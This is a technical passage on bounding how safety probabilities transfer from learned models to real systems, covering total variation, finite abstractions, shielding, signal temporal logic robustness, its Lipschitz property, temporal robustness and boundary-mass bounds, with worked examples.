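The proof assumes that if a real state is unsafe, its latent state is marked unsafe too, and likewise for the target. Delgrange and colleagues call these marks labels. They assume that the function that labels real states is known, and copy its output into bits of the latent state reserved for it, which guarantees that the encoder preserves the labels. *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* also assumes that the encoder preserves labels.

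The encoder contains the indicator of the unsafe set. Two real states 1 mm apart on either side of the wall get different latent states, at distance 1 under the discrete metric, so the jump is now in φ. The transition loss can therefore be large even when the prediction error is small in metres. In the earlier case, where the model stops 1 mm short of the wall and the real vehicle stops 1 mm past it, the encoded next states differ in the unsafe bit and TV is 1.

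We can estimate this loss from real runs, and so measure how often the model is wrong about the boundary, but only if the labels are right. Suppose a position sensor gives the wrong label in a fraction m of the visited states. The two values can then differ by up to 1 in those states, and the argument above gives an error bound of (m + γ · L) / (1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, one wrong label in a thousand adds up to 0.1 to the error.

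### Smooth noise on a continuous state space

Total variation can also be small on a continuous state space if the noise is smooth enough. In control theory, researchers often verify a continuous system by dividing its states into small cells, choosing a representative point in each, and computing transition probabilities between the cells. Lavaei, Soudjani and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, survey these finite abstractions and the conditions that justify them. One condition is that, under a fixed policy, the next state x′ has a density t(x′ | x) that is Lipschitz in the present state:

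|t(x′ | x) − t(x′ | y)| ≤ h · |x − y|, for all x, y and x′.

Over a horizon of N steps, the probability of satisfying a safety or temporal logic requirement then differs between the system and its abstraction by at most

N · δ · h · V,

where δ is the grid size and V is the volume of the state space.

Moving the present state to its cell's representative point changes the density of the next state by at most h · δ at every point, and by at most h · δ · V in total. The expected value of any function between 0 and 1 therefore changes by at most h · δ · V. This holds even if the function jumps, because the expectation averages it over a density that barely changes. Each step adds an error of at most this size.

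Laurenti and Lahijanian (2023), in *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems*, similarly assume that the probability of moving into any given set is Lipschitz in the state and the action. The safety probability still jumps at the edge of the safe set, as in the reach-avoid recursion, but the expected future value is now Lipschitz. Laurenti and Lahijanian prove that finite abstractions converge to the best achievable safety probability.

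A grid cell must not straddle this jump, because no single label would be right for a cell containing both safe and unsafe states. Lavaei and colleagues design their abstraction to meet this requirement. The requirement is again label preservation, which is easier to achieve when an engineer draws the grid than when a network learns it.

For a numerical example, let the next state be 0.8 times the present one plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 m, on a range 2 m long. The density constant h is then about 4.8 per square metre. With a 1 mm grid and ten steps, the error is at most 10 × 0.001 × 4.8 × 2, or about 0.097. Much of this is slack, because the formula assumes the largest possible change at every point of the range. The exact total variation between the two Gaussians is at most 0.0016 per step, which gives 0.016 over ten steps and needs no volume factor. (Lavaei and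 colleagues also mention adaptive grids, which reduce the slack.)

As the noise shrinks, the error bound grows without limit. With a standard deviation of 2 cm, h is a hundred times larger and the bound is 9.7, while the exact calculation still gives 0.16. A finer grid can offset this growth, but the number of cells grows exponentially with the dimension of the state. A 1 mm grid over 2 m has 2,000 cells in one dimension and about 6 × 10¹⁹ in six.

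Keeping the indicator is not always the best choice, even with smooth noise. Laurenti and Lahijanian consider a random walk with steps of standard deviation 0.1 that starts within 0.25 of the origin and should stay between −1 and 1 for ten steps. It does so with a probability of about 0.99. They bound this probability from below with a barrier function, which must be at least 1 on the unsafe set and non-negative elsewhere. The lower bound is 1 minus the function's largest starting value, minus its largest expected increase from any point in the safe set for each step. The indicator of the unsafe set is a barrier function, but its expected increase from the edge of the safe set is 1/2, so ten steps subtract 5 and the lower bound is no better than 0. A polynomial of degree 4 gives a lower bound of 0.8275.

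### From an error in metres to an error in probability

The abstraction error measures the difference between a known system and its grid, and a learned model adds a further error. Smooth noise limits this error too. Suppose the learned model and the real system have the same Gaussian noise, with standard deviation σ, and their predictions of the mean next state differ by at most e. The total variation distance per step is then at most e/(σ√(2π)), or about 0.4 · e/σ. With an error of 1 mm per step and σ = 20 cm, the bound is about 0.002 per step and 0.02 over ten steps.

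The assumption of equal noise matters a great deal. If the model's means are exact but its noise has a standard deviation of 22 cm instead of 20 cm, TV is 0.046 per step, 23 times the TV from the 1 mm error. Over ten steps the bound allows a difference of up to 0.38. Relations that tolerate small errors in both output and probability are less sensitive to such mismatches, but they need a margin around the unsafe set.

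### Estimating total variation

If there are finitely many states, we can learn the transition probabilities in total variation by counting transitions. With k possible next states and n visits to a state-action pair, the expected total variation distance between the observed frequencies and the true probabilities is at most ½ · √((k − 1)/n).

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses such bounds in a shield for finite systems. The agent may take an action only if a backup policy could afterwards keep the probability of a violation below a threshold. Otherwise, the backup policy acts. When the transition probabilities are unknown, the method can estimate them from data and compute the violation probability on the estimated model. The guarantee then assumes that the estimate is within ε′/H of the true probabilities in total variation at every state-action pair, where H is the horizon,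 so the errors over a run add up to at most ε′.

This is a demanding assumption. For ε′ = 0.05 and a horizon of 100 steps, TV must be at most 0.0005 everywhere. With ten possible next states, the counting formula requires nine million visits to each state-action pair, and nearly that many are needed if the next states are about equally likely. Goodall and Belardinelli also describe a version for larger problems, which uses a neural world model. The safety guarantees for this version assume that the model is correctly calibrated.

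*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures the TV distance in experiments where the true probabilities are known. The shields made exploration safer, and the mean TV fell as the agent explored. However, a small mean doesn't establish the condition in *RECREG*, which must hold at every pair. An estimate that is completely wrong at one pair in a thousand and perfect at the rest has a mean TV of 0.001. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses a set of possible transition probabilities, so it doesn't need a single TV bound. It takes the worst case over this set only for the safety requirement, so errors in parts of the system that don't affect safety have no effect.

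On a continuous state space, samples alone can't establish that TV is small. Suppose the model predicts a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. Divide this range into a million million equal cells, and let the real distribution be uniform on a random half of them. TV is 1/2, but samples from the two distributions look the same until enough of them fall into the same cells, which takes on the order of a million samples. More cells would require more samples, so no sample size is enough in every case. An upper bound on TV therefore needs an assumption about the smoothness of the real distribution, such as a Lipschitz density.

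Another possibility is to bound TV through the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Pinsker's inequality allows:

TV ≤ √(KL/2).

In the braking example, KL is 0.031, so Pinsker's inequality gives an upper bound of 0.125 on TV, whose true value is 0.0995. *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) introduced a shield that estimates the probability of a violation by sampling possible futures from a learned model, and bounded the error of this estimate for both the true and the learned dynamics. *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* uses Pinsker's inequality to extend the result for learned dynamics to continuous states.

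This condition is natural because training a model by maximum likelihood lowers KL. But the training loss is KL plus the real system's entropy, which is unknown, so we can't calculate KL from the loss. This method also learns the labels, using a cost predictor trained along with the dynamics to estimate which sampled states are unsafe. Even if the learned dynamics were perfect, the predictor could misjudge states close to the boundary.

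## Signed distance and the robustness of temporal logic formulas

Total variation keeps the indicator but ignores how far apart states are. We can instead go on measuring errors in metres and replace the indicator with a function that changes gradually. For an unsafe set U, a natural choice is the signed distance s(x): the distance from the state x to the boundary of U, with a plus sign if x is outside U and a minus sign if x is inside. In the braking example the signed distance is the gap D itself, so the guaranteed mean gap of 0.45 m was already a guarantee about signed distance. (A guaranteed mean does not by itself limit the probability of collision.)

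Signed distance has Lipschitz constant 1. Suppose first that x and y are both outside U. By the triangle inequality, the distance from x to any boundary point b is at most d(x, y) + d(y, b). Choosing b as close to y as possible gives s(x) ≤ d(x, y) + s(y), and exchanging x and y gives the reverse inequality. The same argument works if both states are inside U. If x is outside and y is inside, the straight line between them crosses the boundary at some point z. Then s(x) is at most d(x, z), and −s(y) is at most d(z, y), so

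s(x) − s(y) ≤ d(x, z) + d(z, y) = d(x, y).

The last case needs a continuous path between the two states. A grid of states 10 cm apart has no such path, so we would have to measure the distance to the nearest state on the other side. A safe state and its unsafe neighbour then get the values +10 cm and −10 cm, which differ by 20 cm, so the Lipschitz constant is 2.

The sign of s recovers the indicator everywhere except on the boundary. A point x is safe if s(x) is positive and unsafe if s(x) is negative. If s(x) is zero, x is on the boundary, and s does not show whether the boundary belongs to U. A wall that the vehicle may touch therefore has the same signed distance as one it may not touch. If the unsafe set is a painted line of zero thickness, the whole set is its own boundary, so s is zero on the line and positive everywhere else.

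### Formulas about whole runs

Safety requirements usually concern a whole run and often involve deadlines. Signal temporal logic (STL) is a language for such requirements. Maler and Nickovic introduced it in 2004 by adding predicates over real values to an older logic of timed events, according to Nenzi's (2019) lecture slides *Signal Temporal Logic*. A predicate is a statement h(x) ≥ 0 about the state x at one moment, and h is its predicate function. For example, "the gap is at most 0.6 m" has the predicate function 0.6 − gap.

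The table lists the ways to combine predicates into larger formulas. The last column gives the robustness ρ, a real number that replaces the truth value.

| Formula | True at time t if | Robustness at time t |
|---|---|---|
| h(x) ≥ 0 | h(x(t)) ≥ 0 | h(x(t)) |
| not φ | φ is false at t | −ρ(φ, t) |
| φ and ψ | both are true at t | min of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t) |
| φ or ψ | at least one is true at t | max of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t) |
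| always[a, b] φ | φ is true at every time from t + a to t + b | min of ρ(φ, t′) over these times t′ |
| eventually[a, b] φ | φ is true at some time from t + a to t + b | max of ρ(φ, t′) over these times t′ |
| φ until[a, b] ψ | ψ is true at some time t′ from t + a to t + b, and φ is true at every time from t to t′ | max over t′ of the smaller of ρ(ψ, t′) and the min of ρ(φ, t″) from t to t′ |

In continuous time a smallest or largest value may not exist, and the infimum or supremum takes its place.

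These rules come from Fainekos and Pappas (2009), *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*. They worked with metric temporal logic, a close relative of STL in which a predicate is a set of states, and defined the predicate's robustness as the signed distance to that set, positive inside it. Their basic "until" requires φ only strictly between t and t′, while the version in the table also requires it at t and t′.

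A formula is true if its robustness is positive and false if its robustness is negative. For a predicate this follows from the definition, and the rule for each operator preserves it. The robustness of an "and" formula is the smaller of its two parts' values. If that value is positive, both parts are true, and if it is negative, at least one part is false. "Or" uses the larger value, so the same argument works with the roles exchanged. "Not" reverses both the sign and the truth value. The same reasoning covers the temporal operators, which combine values from many moments instead of two parts.

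### A reach-avoid formula by hand

Suppose a vehicle has to dock at a wall. Within 4 seconds it must come within 0.6 m of the wall, and it must not touch the wall before or on arrival. As a formula, this is

(gap above 0) until[0, 4] (gap at most 0.6).

A sensor records the gap once a second. The vehicle approaches quickly, comes closer than it needs to and then backs away a little.

| Time (s) | Gap (m) | 0.6 − gap | Smallest gap so far | Smaller of the last two columns |
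|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | −2.40 | 3.00 | −2.40 |
| 1 | 1.30 | −0.70 | 1.30 | −0.70 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The robustness is 0.20 m, the largest value in the last column, which corresponds to the arrival at 2 seconds. If the deadline were 1 second instead of 4, the robustness would be −0.70 m, because the vehicle would still be 0.70 m short of the target.

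The calculation has the same structure as the event indicator for reach-avoid problems, which is a sum of products of state indicators, except that it uses min instead of multiplication and max instead of addition.

Because of "until", the formula does not constrain the vehicle after it arrives. To keep the vehicle off the wall afterwards as well, an engineer could require "always[0, 4] gap above 0, and eventually[0, 4] gap at most 0.6". The robustness of that formula is the smaller of 0.15 m and 0.45 m, so it equals the vehicle's smallest recorded gap, 0.15 m.

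### Why robustness is Lipschitz

Let x and y be two signals that are never more than δ apart, and let L be the largest Lipschitz constant among the predicate functions in a formula φ. At every time t,

|ρ(φ, x, t) − ρ(φ, y, t)| ≤ L · δ.

The proof is by induction on the structure of the formula, starting with the predicates. For a single predicate, the inequality is the Lipschitz condition on h. Negation changes the sign of both values, so the absolute difference between them stays the same.

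For "and", suppose that the two parts have robustness a and b on x, and a′ and b′ on y, and that a′ is within L · δ of a and b′ within L · δ of b. Then a′ ≥ a − L · δ ≥ min(a, b) − L · δ, and the same lower bound holds for b′. Therefore

min(a′, b′) ≥ min(a, b) − L · δ.

Swapping the two signals gives the reverse inequality, so the two minima differ by at most L · δ. The same bound holds for "or" because max(a, b) = −min(−a, −b).

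The argument works for any number of values, even infinitely many if min and max are replaced by infimum and supremum, so it covers "always" and "eventually". It also covers "until", which combines a min over the values of φ, a min with ψ and a max over t′, none of which increases the bound.

The constant therefore doesn't grow with the length of the formula or the horizon, as it would if the rules summed values over time.

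Several later papers state the Lipschitz property explicitly. *Lipschitz Continuity of Signal Temporal Logic Robustness Measures* (Akella, Badithela and colleagues, 2023) proves it by induction for formulas that may include "until". (The paper defines the distance between signals as a minimum over time, but the proof needs the maximum.) It then uses the property to build a controller from a single successful demonstration. If the demonstration has robustness ρ and the Lipschitz constant is L, a system that always stays less than ρ/L away from the demonstration also satisfies the formula.

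Renganathan's Theorem 15 covers real-valued random processes with continuous paths and formulas without "until". The bound holds for each path and depends only on deviations within the formula's horizon, which is how far ahead the formula looks. For example, "always in the next 5 seconds, eventually within 3 seconds" has a horizon of 8 seconds. In *Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-Time Systems*, Das, Monir and colleagues (2026) prove the property for vector-valued signals, again for formulas without "until", and use it to compute a lower bound on the largest disturbance a system can tolerate.

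The Lipschitz property lets us use a learned model to show that a formula holds on the real system. If the trajectory error is at most ε and the model's run has robustness above L · ε, the real run has positive robustness and satisfies the formula. The docking run has a robustness of 0.20 m and L = 1, so with a trajectory error of at most 0.05 m the real robustness is at least 0.15 m. In *Formal Verification of Safety Critical Autonomous Systems via Bayesian Optimization*, Akella, Rosolia and colleagues (2020) apply this argument to a Segway robot and its simulator, for "always" and "eventually" formulas. They search for the environment in which the simulated robustness is lowest. If that value is at least L · ε, the probability that the real robot satisfies the formula is at least the probability that the trajectory error stays within ε.

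The same property limits what can happen between samples. If a vehicle moves at no more than 1 m/s and a sensor samples its position every 0.1 seconds, the vehicle is never more than 0.05 m from its position at the nearest sample. If the smallest sampled gap is 0.20 m, the gap is therefore always at least 0.15 m. In the docking run, the vehicle moves up to 1.7 m between samples, so it could have touched the wall without the sensor recording it. For formulas with deadlines, Fainekos and Pappas also need conditions on the sampling times, since a short time window might otherwise contain no sample.

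### The distance to the nearest violation

Ideally, the robustness of a run would be the smallest change that alters the truth of the formula. Fainekos and Pappas define this quantity as the distance from the signal to the nearest signal with the other truth value, measured by the largest deviation over time. The distance is given a positive sign if the formula is true and a negative sign if it is false. We call this the exact robustness, to distinguish it from the recursive value given by the rules in the table.

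Fainekos and Pappas prove that the recursive value is never larger in magnitude than the exact one. When the predicate functions are signed distances with constant 1, this follows from the Lipschitz property. Let x be the given signal and y any signal with the other truth value. The recursive values ρ(x) and ρ(y) can't both be positive or both negative, so |ρ(x)| is at most |ρ(x) − ρ(y)|, which is at most the distance between x and y. This holds for every such y, so every signal closer to x than |ρ(x)| has the same truth value as x. Fainekos and Pappas picture these signals as a tube around x.

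In the docking example, the two values agree. Raising the gap at 2 seconds by slightly more than 0.20 m puts the vehicle outside the target, and lowering the gap at 3 seconds by 0.15 m makes the vehicle touch the wall before it has arrived. Together these changes make the formula false, and no smaller change can do so.

The recursive and exact robustness can also be far apart. The formula "x is above 0 or x is at most 0" is true for every x. Its parts have the predicate functions x and −x, so its recursive robustness is max(x, −x) = |x|. At x = 0 this is zero, but the exact robustness is infinite because no change to the signal could make the formula false.

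Fainekos and Pappas give a milder example with two overlapping intervals. If x must stay in (−1, 2) or (−2, 1) and is constantly 0, each interval has an edge at distance 1, so the recursive value is 1. Together the intervals cover (−2, 2), so the exact value is 2. In both examples the values differ because the recursion evaluates "or" as the larger of two distances, while the distance to the edge of the combined set can be greater than either.

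Such formulas arise easily in practice. A map might divide a 10 m corridor into two 5 m tiles, and the requirement to stay in the corridor might be written as "in the first tile or in the second". A robot on the line between the tiles then has robustness zero, although it is 5 m from each end. Using the signed distance to the whole corridor as a single predicate function gives the correct value of 5 m.

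The way a reach-avoid formula is written can also affect its recursive robustness. Suppose the docking vehicle's recorded gaps are 3.0, 0.6 and 0.4 m. The formula "gap above 0 until gap at most 0.6" has robustness 0.2. The formula "gap above 0.6 until gap between 0 and 0.6", where the first part has to hold only before the arrival, is true for the same signals, but its recursive robustness is 0. The sample at 0.6 m lies on the border between the two parts, so it has robustness zero for both, even though a sample slightly to either side would still satisfy the formula. Fainekos and Pappas give a similar example with two samples, in which the exact robustness is 0.5 and the recursive rules give 0.

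Fainekos and Pappas prove that the recursive value is exact if the formula is true and combines its predicates only with "and" and "always". Plain avoidance is such a formula, so a run that stays outside the unsafe set has a robustness equal to its smallest signed distance, which is exactly the perturbation it can tolerate. When such a formula is false, the recursive value can understate the violation. If the state must satisfy x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0 and stays at (−3, −4), the recursive value is −4, but the nearest permitted state is the origin, at distance 5.

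Computing the exact value usually takes too long. For a finite sampled signal, Fainekos and Pappas describe a method that goes through every possible sequence of truth values for the predicates. With two predicates and 100 samples, there are 4^100 sequences, or about 10^60. The recursive rules avoid this enumeration by working directly on the given signal.

### Zero robustness decides nothing

A formula with robustness zero may be true or false. In an example from Renganathan, a signal equals 5 and is required to be at least 5. This requirement is true and has robustness 0. Its negation is false but also has robustness 0, since −0 = 0.

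Robustness can also be zero when the signal never touches a boundary. Fainekos and Pappas consider the signal e^(−t), which approaches 0 without reaching it. The signal does not satisfy "eventually x is at most 0", even with unlimited time, but its robustness is the supremum of −e^(−t), which is 0.

Some papers, including the 2023 paper by Akella and colleagues, avoid the ambiguity by defining a robustness measure as a function that is at least 0 exactly when the formula is true. For some formulas, no continuous function satisfies this definition. For "x is not at least 0", the function would have to be non-negative at every x below 0 and negative at 0, so it would be discontinuous at 0. A Lipschitz robustness measure therefore requires the weaker condition, under which a value of 0 does not determine whether the formula is true.

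That paper's proof also uses a predicate function equal to minus the distance to the set where the predicate is true. This function is Lipschitz, but it is zero throughout the set, so a tube around a demonstration would have no width. The signed distance avoids this problem because, inside the set, it increases with distance from the edge.

A safety guarantee should count zero robustness as a violation. The robustness on the learned model must then be strictly greater than L · ε, because at equality the real robustness could be zero. Equality is enough only if states on the boundary count as safe. Counting zero as a violation occasionally causes a false alarm, as with the robot on the line between two map tiles.

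### Margins in arbitrary units

STL allows any predicate function with the right sign, and different functions for the same set give different robustness values. Miller and Sznaier (2021), in *Bounding the Distance to Unsafe Sets with Convex Optimization*, show the effect on a two-dimensional system whose unsafe set is a half-disc of radius 0.5. The flat edge of the half-disc lies on the line x₁ + x₂ = −0.7, and the trajectories come within 0.2831 of it. The function

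(√2/2) · (x₁ + x₂ + 0.7)

is the signed distance to the line, so it equals 0.283 at the point of closest approach. Without the factor √2/2 it would equal 0.400 there, and with a factor of 5 it would equal 2.00. The line and the trajectories are the same in all three cases.

An earlier measure, the safety margin, uses the values of such functions to express how safe a system is. Miller and Sznaier point out that multiplying all the functions by a positive constant multiplies the margin by the same constant but leaves the distance to the unsafe set unchanged. A safety margin of 2.00 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which functions produced it.

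Dividing the robustness by the Lipschitz constant removes the arbitrary factor. The three versions above have constants 1, √2 and 5√2, and 0.283/1, 0.400/√2 and 2.00/(5√2) all equal 0.283. The condition that robustness exceed L · ε already includes the constant, so rescaling a single predicate does not change whether the condition holds.

For a curved function, dividing by L doesn't recover the whole distance. Let r be a robot's distance from the centre of a round pillar of radius 1 m. The signed distance to the pillar is r − 1, but engineers often prefer r² − 1, which is a polynomial in the coordinates. Its slope is 2r, so if the robot stays within 3 m of the centre, the Lipschitz constant is 6. At r = 1.1 m the robot is 0.1 m from the pillar, but the polynomial's value of 0.21 guarantees a margin of only 0.21/6 = 0.035 m. Without a limit on r, the polynomial has no Lipschitz constant.

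Mixed units are also a problem, because min compares numbers that may not be comparable. Suppose a vehicle is 0.4 m from an obstacle and 3 km/h below the speed limit. The robustness of "no collision and no speeding" is then 0.4, set by the gap. If the gap is recorded in centimetres, the two values are 40 and 3, and the robustness is 3, set by the speed. It is better to choose one distance between states that weighs position against speed, and to divide each predicate function by its own Lipschitz constant under that distance before combining them. For a true formula, the certified margin is then never smaller than the one obtained by dividing the final value by the largest constant.

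Signed distance can be hard to compute for a complicated set, and it is harder still to compute the smallest distance between that set and any trajectory from a set of starting points. Miller and Sznaier compute lower bounds on this smallest distance by solving a series of convex optimisation problems. A positive lower bound is enough to show safety, and under mild conditions the bounds converge to the true distance.

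### Errors in timing

Two signals that differ only by a short delay can still have a large maximum deviation. If the real vehicle follows exactly the same path as the model at 20 m/s but runs 0.1 seconds behind, the two are 2 m apart at every moment.

Signals that switch suddenly are worse. Let the position of a gate be 0 when it is closed and 1 when it is open, and suppose it switches at 6 seconds. Consider two requirements:

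- At some time between 5 and 10 seconds, the position is at least 0.5.
- At every time between 6.05 and 10 seconds, the position is at least 0.5.

Both requirements have robustness 0.5, although the first would still hold after a delay of almost 4 seconds and the second is false after a delay of 0.1 seconds. The Lipschitz argument guarantees neither requirement under the 0.1-second delay, because the largest deviation is then 1, which is more than the robustness.

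Donzé and Maler (2010), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, proposed measures of how far a signal is from satisfying or violating a formula in space and time. According to *Temporal Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications* (2022), this first attempt at temporal robustness neither analysed its properties nor used it to design controllers.

For a true formula, the temporal robustness is the largest time shift of the signal, in either direction, that keeps the formula true. It describes the gate well, but it cannot replace the signed distance in a transfer bound. A signal that stays 1 mm above a required level tolerates any delay, so its temporal robustness is infinite. Lowering the signal by 2 mm makes the requirement false. A small change in value can thus make the temporal robustness jump, as it does the indicator.

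Reporting both numbers is not enough either. Suppose a vehicle moves 1 m per time step and must cover at least 3 m by step 5. It covers 5 m, so it tolerates a position error of 2 m or a delay of 2 steps, but with both it would cover only 1 m. It tolerates exactly the combinations whose position error in metres and delay in steps add up to at most 2.

Schön and Lindemann (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Robustness of Temporal Logic Tasks using Multi-Objective Reasoning*, therefore define robustness as a set of pairs instead of a number. Each pair consists of a spatial error and a time shift that the signal tolerates together, and the set contains the pairs in which neither value can increase unless the other decreases. For the vehicle these are (2 m, 0 steps), (1 m, 1 step) and (0 m, 2 steps). Schön and Lindemann regard earlier attempts to combine space and time in a single number as heuristics,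 because these attempts do not give the largest errors that a signal can tolerate together.

Computing this set exactly again takes too much computation for most formulas, so Schön and Lindemann use recursive rules. For "and", a pair is included if both parts tolerate it, and for "or", if at least one part does. "Always", "eventually" and "until" extend these rules over time. As with ordinary robustness, the result can understate what the signal tolerates but never overstates it.

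Signed distance simplifies the calculation for a single predicate. For each allowed time shift, the smallest signed distance among all the shifted states is the spatial error that the signal can also tolerate. Schön and Lindemann apply the method to a simulated F-16 fighter jet that must avoid a no-fly zone, leave a threatened corridor by a deadline and climb from below 1,600 feet to above 1,800 feet within a time window. Each of the jet's three coordinates can shift independently by up to 50 time steps, to represent sensor delays and misaligned clocks. If the shifts are whole steps, there are 101³, or about a million, shifted states at each moment.

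To use these pairs for a learned model, an engineer needs separate bounds on the model's spatial and timing errors. A W1 bound based on the largest deviation does not provide them, because it counts every delay as a spatial error.

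## What a robustness value says about the probability of violation

Robustness is a Lipschitz function of the whole run, so the basic transfer bound limits how far its mean can differ between the learned model and the real system. But a safety requirement usually limits the probability of a violation, which the mean robustness does not determine.

Suppose one controller always stops a vehicle 0.1 m before a wall. Another stops it 1.0 m before the wall with probability 0.9, and overshoots the wall's position by 0.5 m with probability 0.1. The second has the higher mean gap, 0.9 × 1.0 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.85 m, even though it hits the wall in one run out of ten and the first never hits it.

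A mean does limit the probability of a violation if the robustness can't exceed some value M. Satisfying runs then contribute at most M to the mean and all other runs at most 0, so the probability of satisfaction is at least the mean divided by M. For the second controller, this lower bound is 0.85, slightly below the true 0.9. In the braking example, if the gap can't exceed 3 m, the guaranteed mean of 0.45 m only implies that the vehicle stops short of the wall in at least 15% of runs.

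Capping the robustness helps because a wide margin in one run can then offset less of a violation in another. With a cap of 0.1 m, the two controllers have means of 0.1 m and 0.04 m, so the first now ranks higher. The cap doesn't increase the Lipschitz constant, and the basic bound still applies.

### Training for robustness and training for probability

Jones, Aksaray and colleagues (2015), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Specifications via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated robot on two tasks, once to maximise the probability of satisfying an STL formula and once to maximise expected robustness. Aksaray, Jones and colleagues (2016), in *Q-Learning for Robust Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, made the same comparison with different rewards. Both papers used forms of Q-learning, an algorithm that learns by trial and error how much reward to expect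 from each action in each state. The robots moved on a grid with some randomness; in the 2016 experiments, a move went in the intended direction with probability 0.93. After training, the researchers ran each policy hundreds of times and recorded how often it satisfied the formula.

| Task | Training runs | Satisfied, trained for probability | Satisfied, trained for robustness | Mean robustness, trained for probability | Mean robustness, trained for robustness |
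|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones: reach a region, then stay away for 4 time units | 300 | 1 | 1 | 0.229 | 0.262 |
| Jones: visit two kinds of region every 4 time units | 1,200 | 0 | 1 | −0.643 | 0.105 |
| Aksaray: reach a corner within 7 time units | 1,700 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.523 | 1.497 |
| Aksaray: visit two regions every 2 time units | 2,000 | 0.732 | 0.936 | 0.084 | 0.422 |

Training for robustness did at least as well on every task as training for the probability of satisfaction, even when judged by that probability. With unlimited training it could not do better, since no policy satisfies the formula more often than the one that maximises the probability of satisfaction. Both papers attribute the advantage to partial credit. A run that almost visits both regions in time has a higher robustness than one that goes nowhere, so the algorithm is rewarded for getting closer. If only satisfaction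 earns a reward, the algorithm searches largely at random until a run satisfies the formula. The results are good evidence that robustness helps training, but the safety figures come from counting violations afterwards.

Jones and colleagues also claim to prove that, for "eventually" formulas, maximising expected robustness maximises the probability of satisfaction. They assume that each grid cell lies wholly inside or wholly outside the target, that robustness is bounded, and that it tends to be higher in cells that are fewer steps from the target or more steps inside it. A version of the two controllers meets these assumptions and contradicts the claim. In this version, a robot starts 0.5 m outside a target, with one move left and two target cells next to it. One action always takes it 0.1 m inside. The other takes it 1.0 m inside with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves it where it is.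 The second action has the higher expected robustness, again 0.85 m, but reaches the target less often. The proof fails because it varies the probability of satisfaction while holding fixed how far inside the target the successful runs get, although changing the policy usually changes both.

The 2016 experiments didn't maximise plain expected robustness either. Q-learning needs a reward at every step, so for "always" formulas Aksaray and colleagues used −e^(−50r), where r is the robustness of the inner requirement at that step. This penalises violations so heavily that, if each controller in the wall example received one such reward per run, the first would average about −0.007 and the second about −7 billion. For "eventually" formulas the reward is e^(50r), which favours the second controller just as heavily. Aksaray and colleagues justify these rewards by arguing that the policy with the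 highest expected sum also has the highest expected logarithm of the sum. That doesn't follow, because taking logarithms preserves the order of single values but can change the order of averages. The 0.936 on the last task therefore comes from an objective that penalises violations much more than mean robustness does.

Another approach is to use a score that averages over time. Standard robustness for an "always" requirement depends only on the worst moment, so it gives an optimiser little information about the rest of the run. Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta (2019), in *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic*, discuss averaged scores and point out that some can be positive when the formula is false. For example, a vehicle that is 1.0 m from the wall at nine moments and 0.5 m past it at the tenth has an average margin of 0.85 m.

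The score that Mehdipour and colleagues propose always has the right sign because it switches to a different formula as soon as one part of the requirement fails, but the switch makes the score jump. If two requirements joined by "and" score 0.44 and just above 0, the combined score is about √(1.44 × 1) − 1 = 0.2. If the second falls just below 0, it drops to about 0. The combined score therefore has no Lipschitz constant, and the basic bound doesn't apply even to its mean.

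### Boundary mass

Renganathan's Theorem 16 bounds the difference in probability directly. Let X be a run of the learned model and Y the matching run of the real system, paired by some coupling. Let Δ be the trajectory error of the pair, and choose any η above 0. For a formula φ whose robustness ρ has Lipschitz constant L,

|P(X satisfies φ) − P(Y satisfies φ)| ≤ P(|ρ(X)| ≤ L · η) + P(Δ > η).

The first term on the right is the boundary mass, the probability that a run satisfies or violates the formula by at most L · η. The second is the probability of a large trajectory error. The proof has four steps:

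1. Pairs in which both runs satisfy φ, or both violate it, contribute equally to the two probabilities. The probabilities therefore differ by at most the probability that exactly one run of the pair satisfies φ.
2. If Δ is at most η, then ρ(X) and ρ(Y) differ by at most L · η.
3. If ρ(X) is also above L · η, then ρ(Y) is positive and both runs satisfy φ. If ρ(X) is below −L · η, then ρ(Y) is negative and both violate it.
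4. The runs can therefore disagree only if |ρ(X)| ≤ L · η or Δ > η, and the sum of these two probabilities is the bound.

Renganathan again leaves out vector-valued signals and "until", but the proof covers them because it uses only the Lipschitz property and the sign of ρ.

In the braking example, L is 1 and we can pair the runs so that the trajectory error is always 0.05 m. With η = 0.05, the second term is zero. The first term is the probability that the model's gap lies between −0.05 and 0.05 m, which is about 0.0092. The true difference between the collision probabilities is 0.0060. Adding the first term to the model's collision probability of 0.0062 bounds the real collision probability at about 0.0155, much closer to the true 0.0122 than the 0.106 from total variation.

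Only the boundary mass on the safe side matters for safety, because a pair of runs makes the real system look worse than the model only if the model's run is safe and the real run is not. The probability that the model's gap lies between 0 and 0.05 m is 0.0060. Adding this to 0.0062 gives 0.0122, so nothing is lost in this example.

The result depends on knowing that the error never exceeds 0.05 m, which is a statement about W-infinity. If the engineer knows only that W1 is at most 0.05 m, the trajectory error averages at most 0.05 m under the best coupling, and Markov's inequality gives

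P(Δ > η) ≤ 0.05/η.

A larger η lowers this term but raises the boundary mass. Their sum is smallest near η = 0.24 m, where the terms are about 0.10 and 0.21, giving an upper bound of about 0.31 on the collision probability. This bound is looser than the exact worst case of 0.22 because the proof adds the two terms as if they never overlapped. When the robustness has a bounded density, the bound at the best η shrinks in proportion to the square root of W1.

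We can measure the boundary mass on either system, since the proof still holds with X and Y exchanged. On the real vehicle it is 0.0165, which gives a valid but looser bound. Engineers will normally use the model because it is easier to run many times. Estimating the boundary mass to within 0.005 with 95% confidence takes about 74,000 independent runs by Hoeffding's inequality, which Renganathan applies to estimates of the satisfaction probability.

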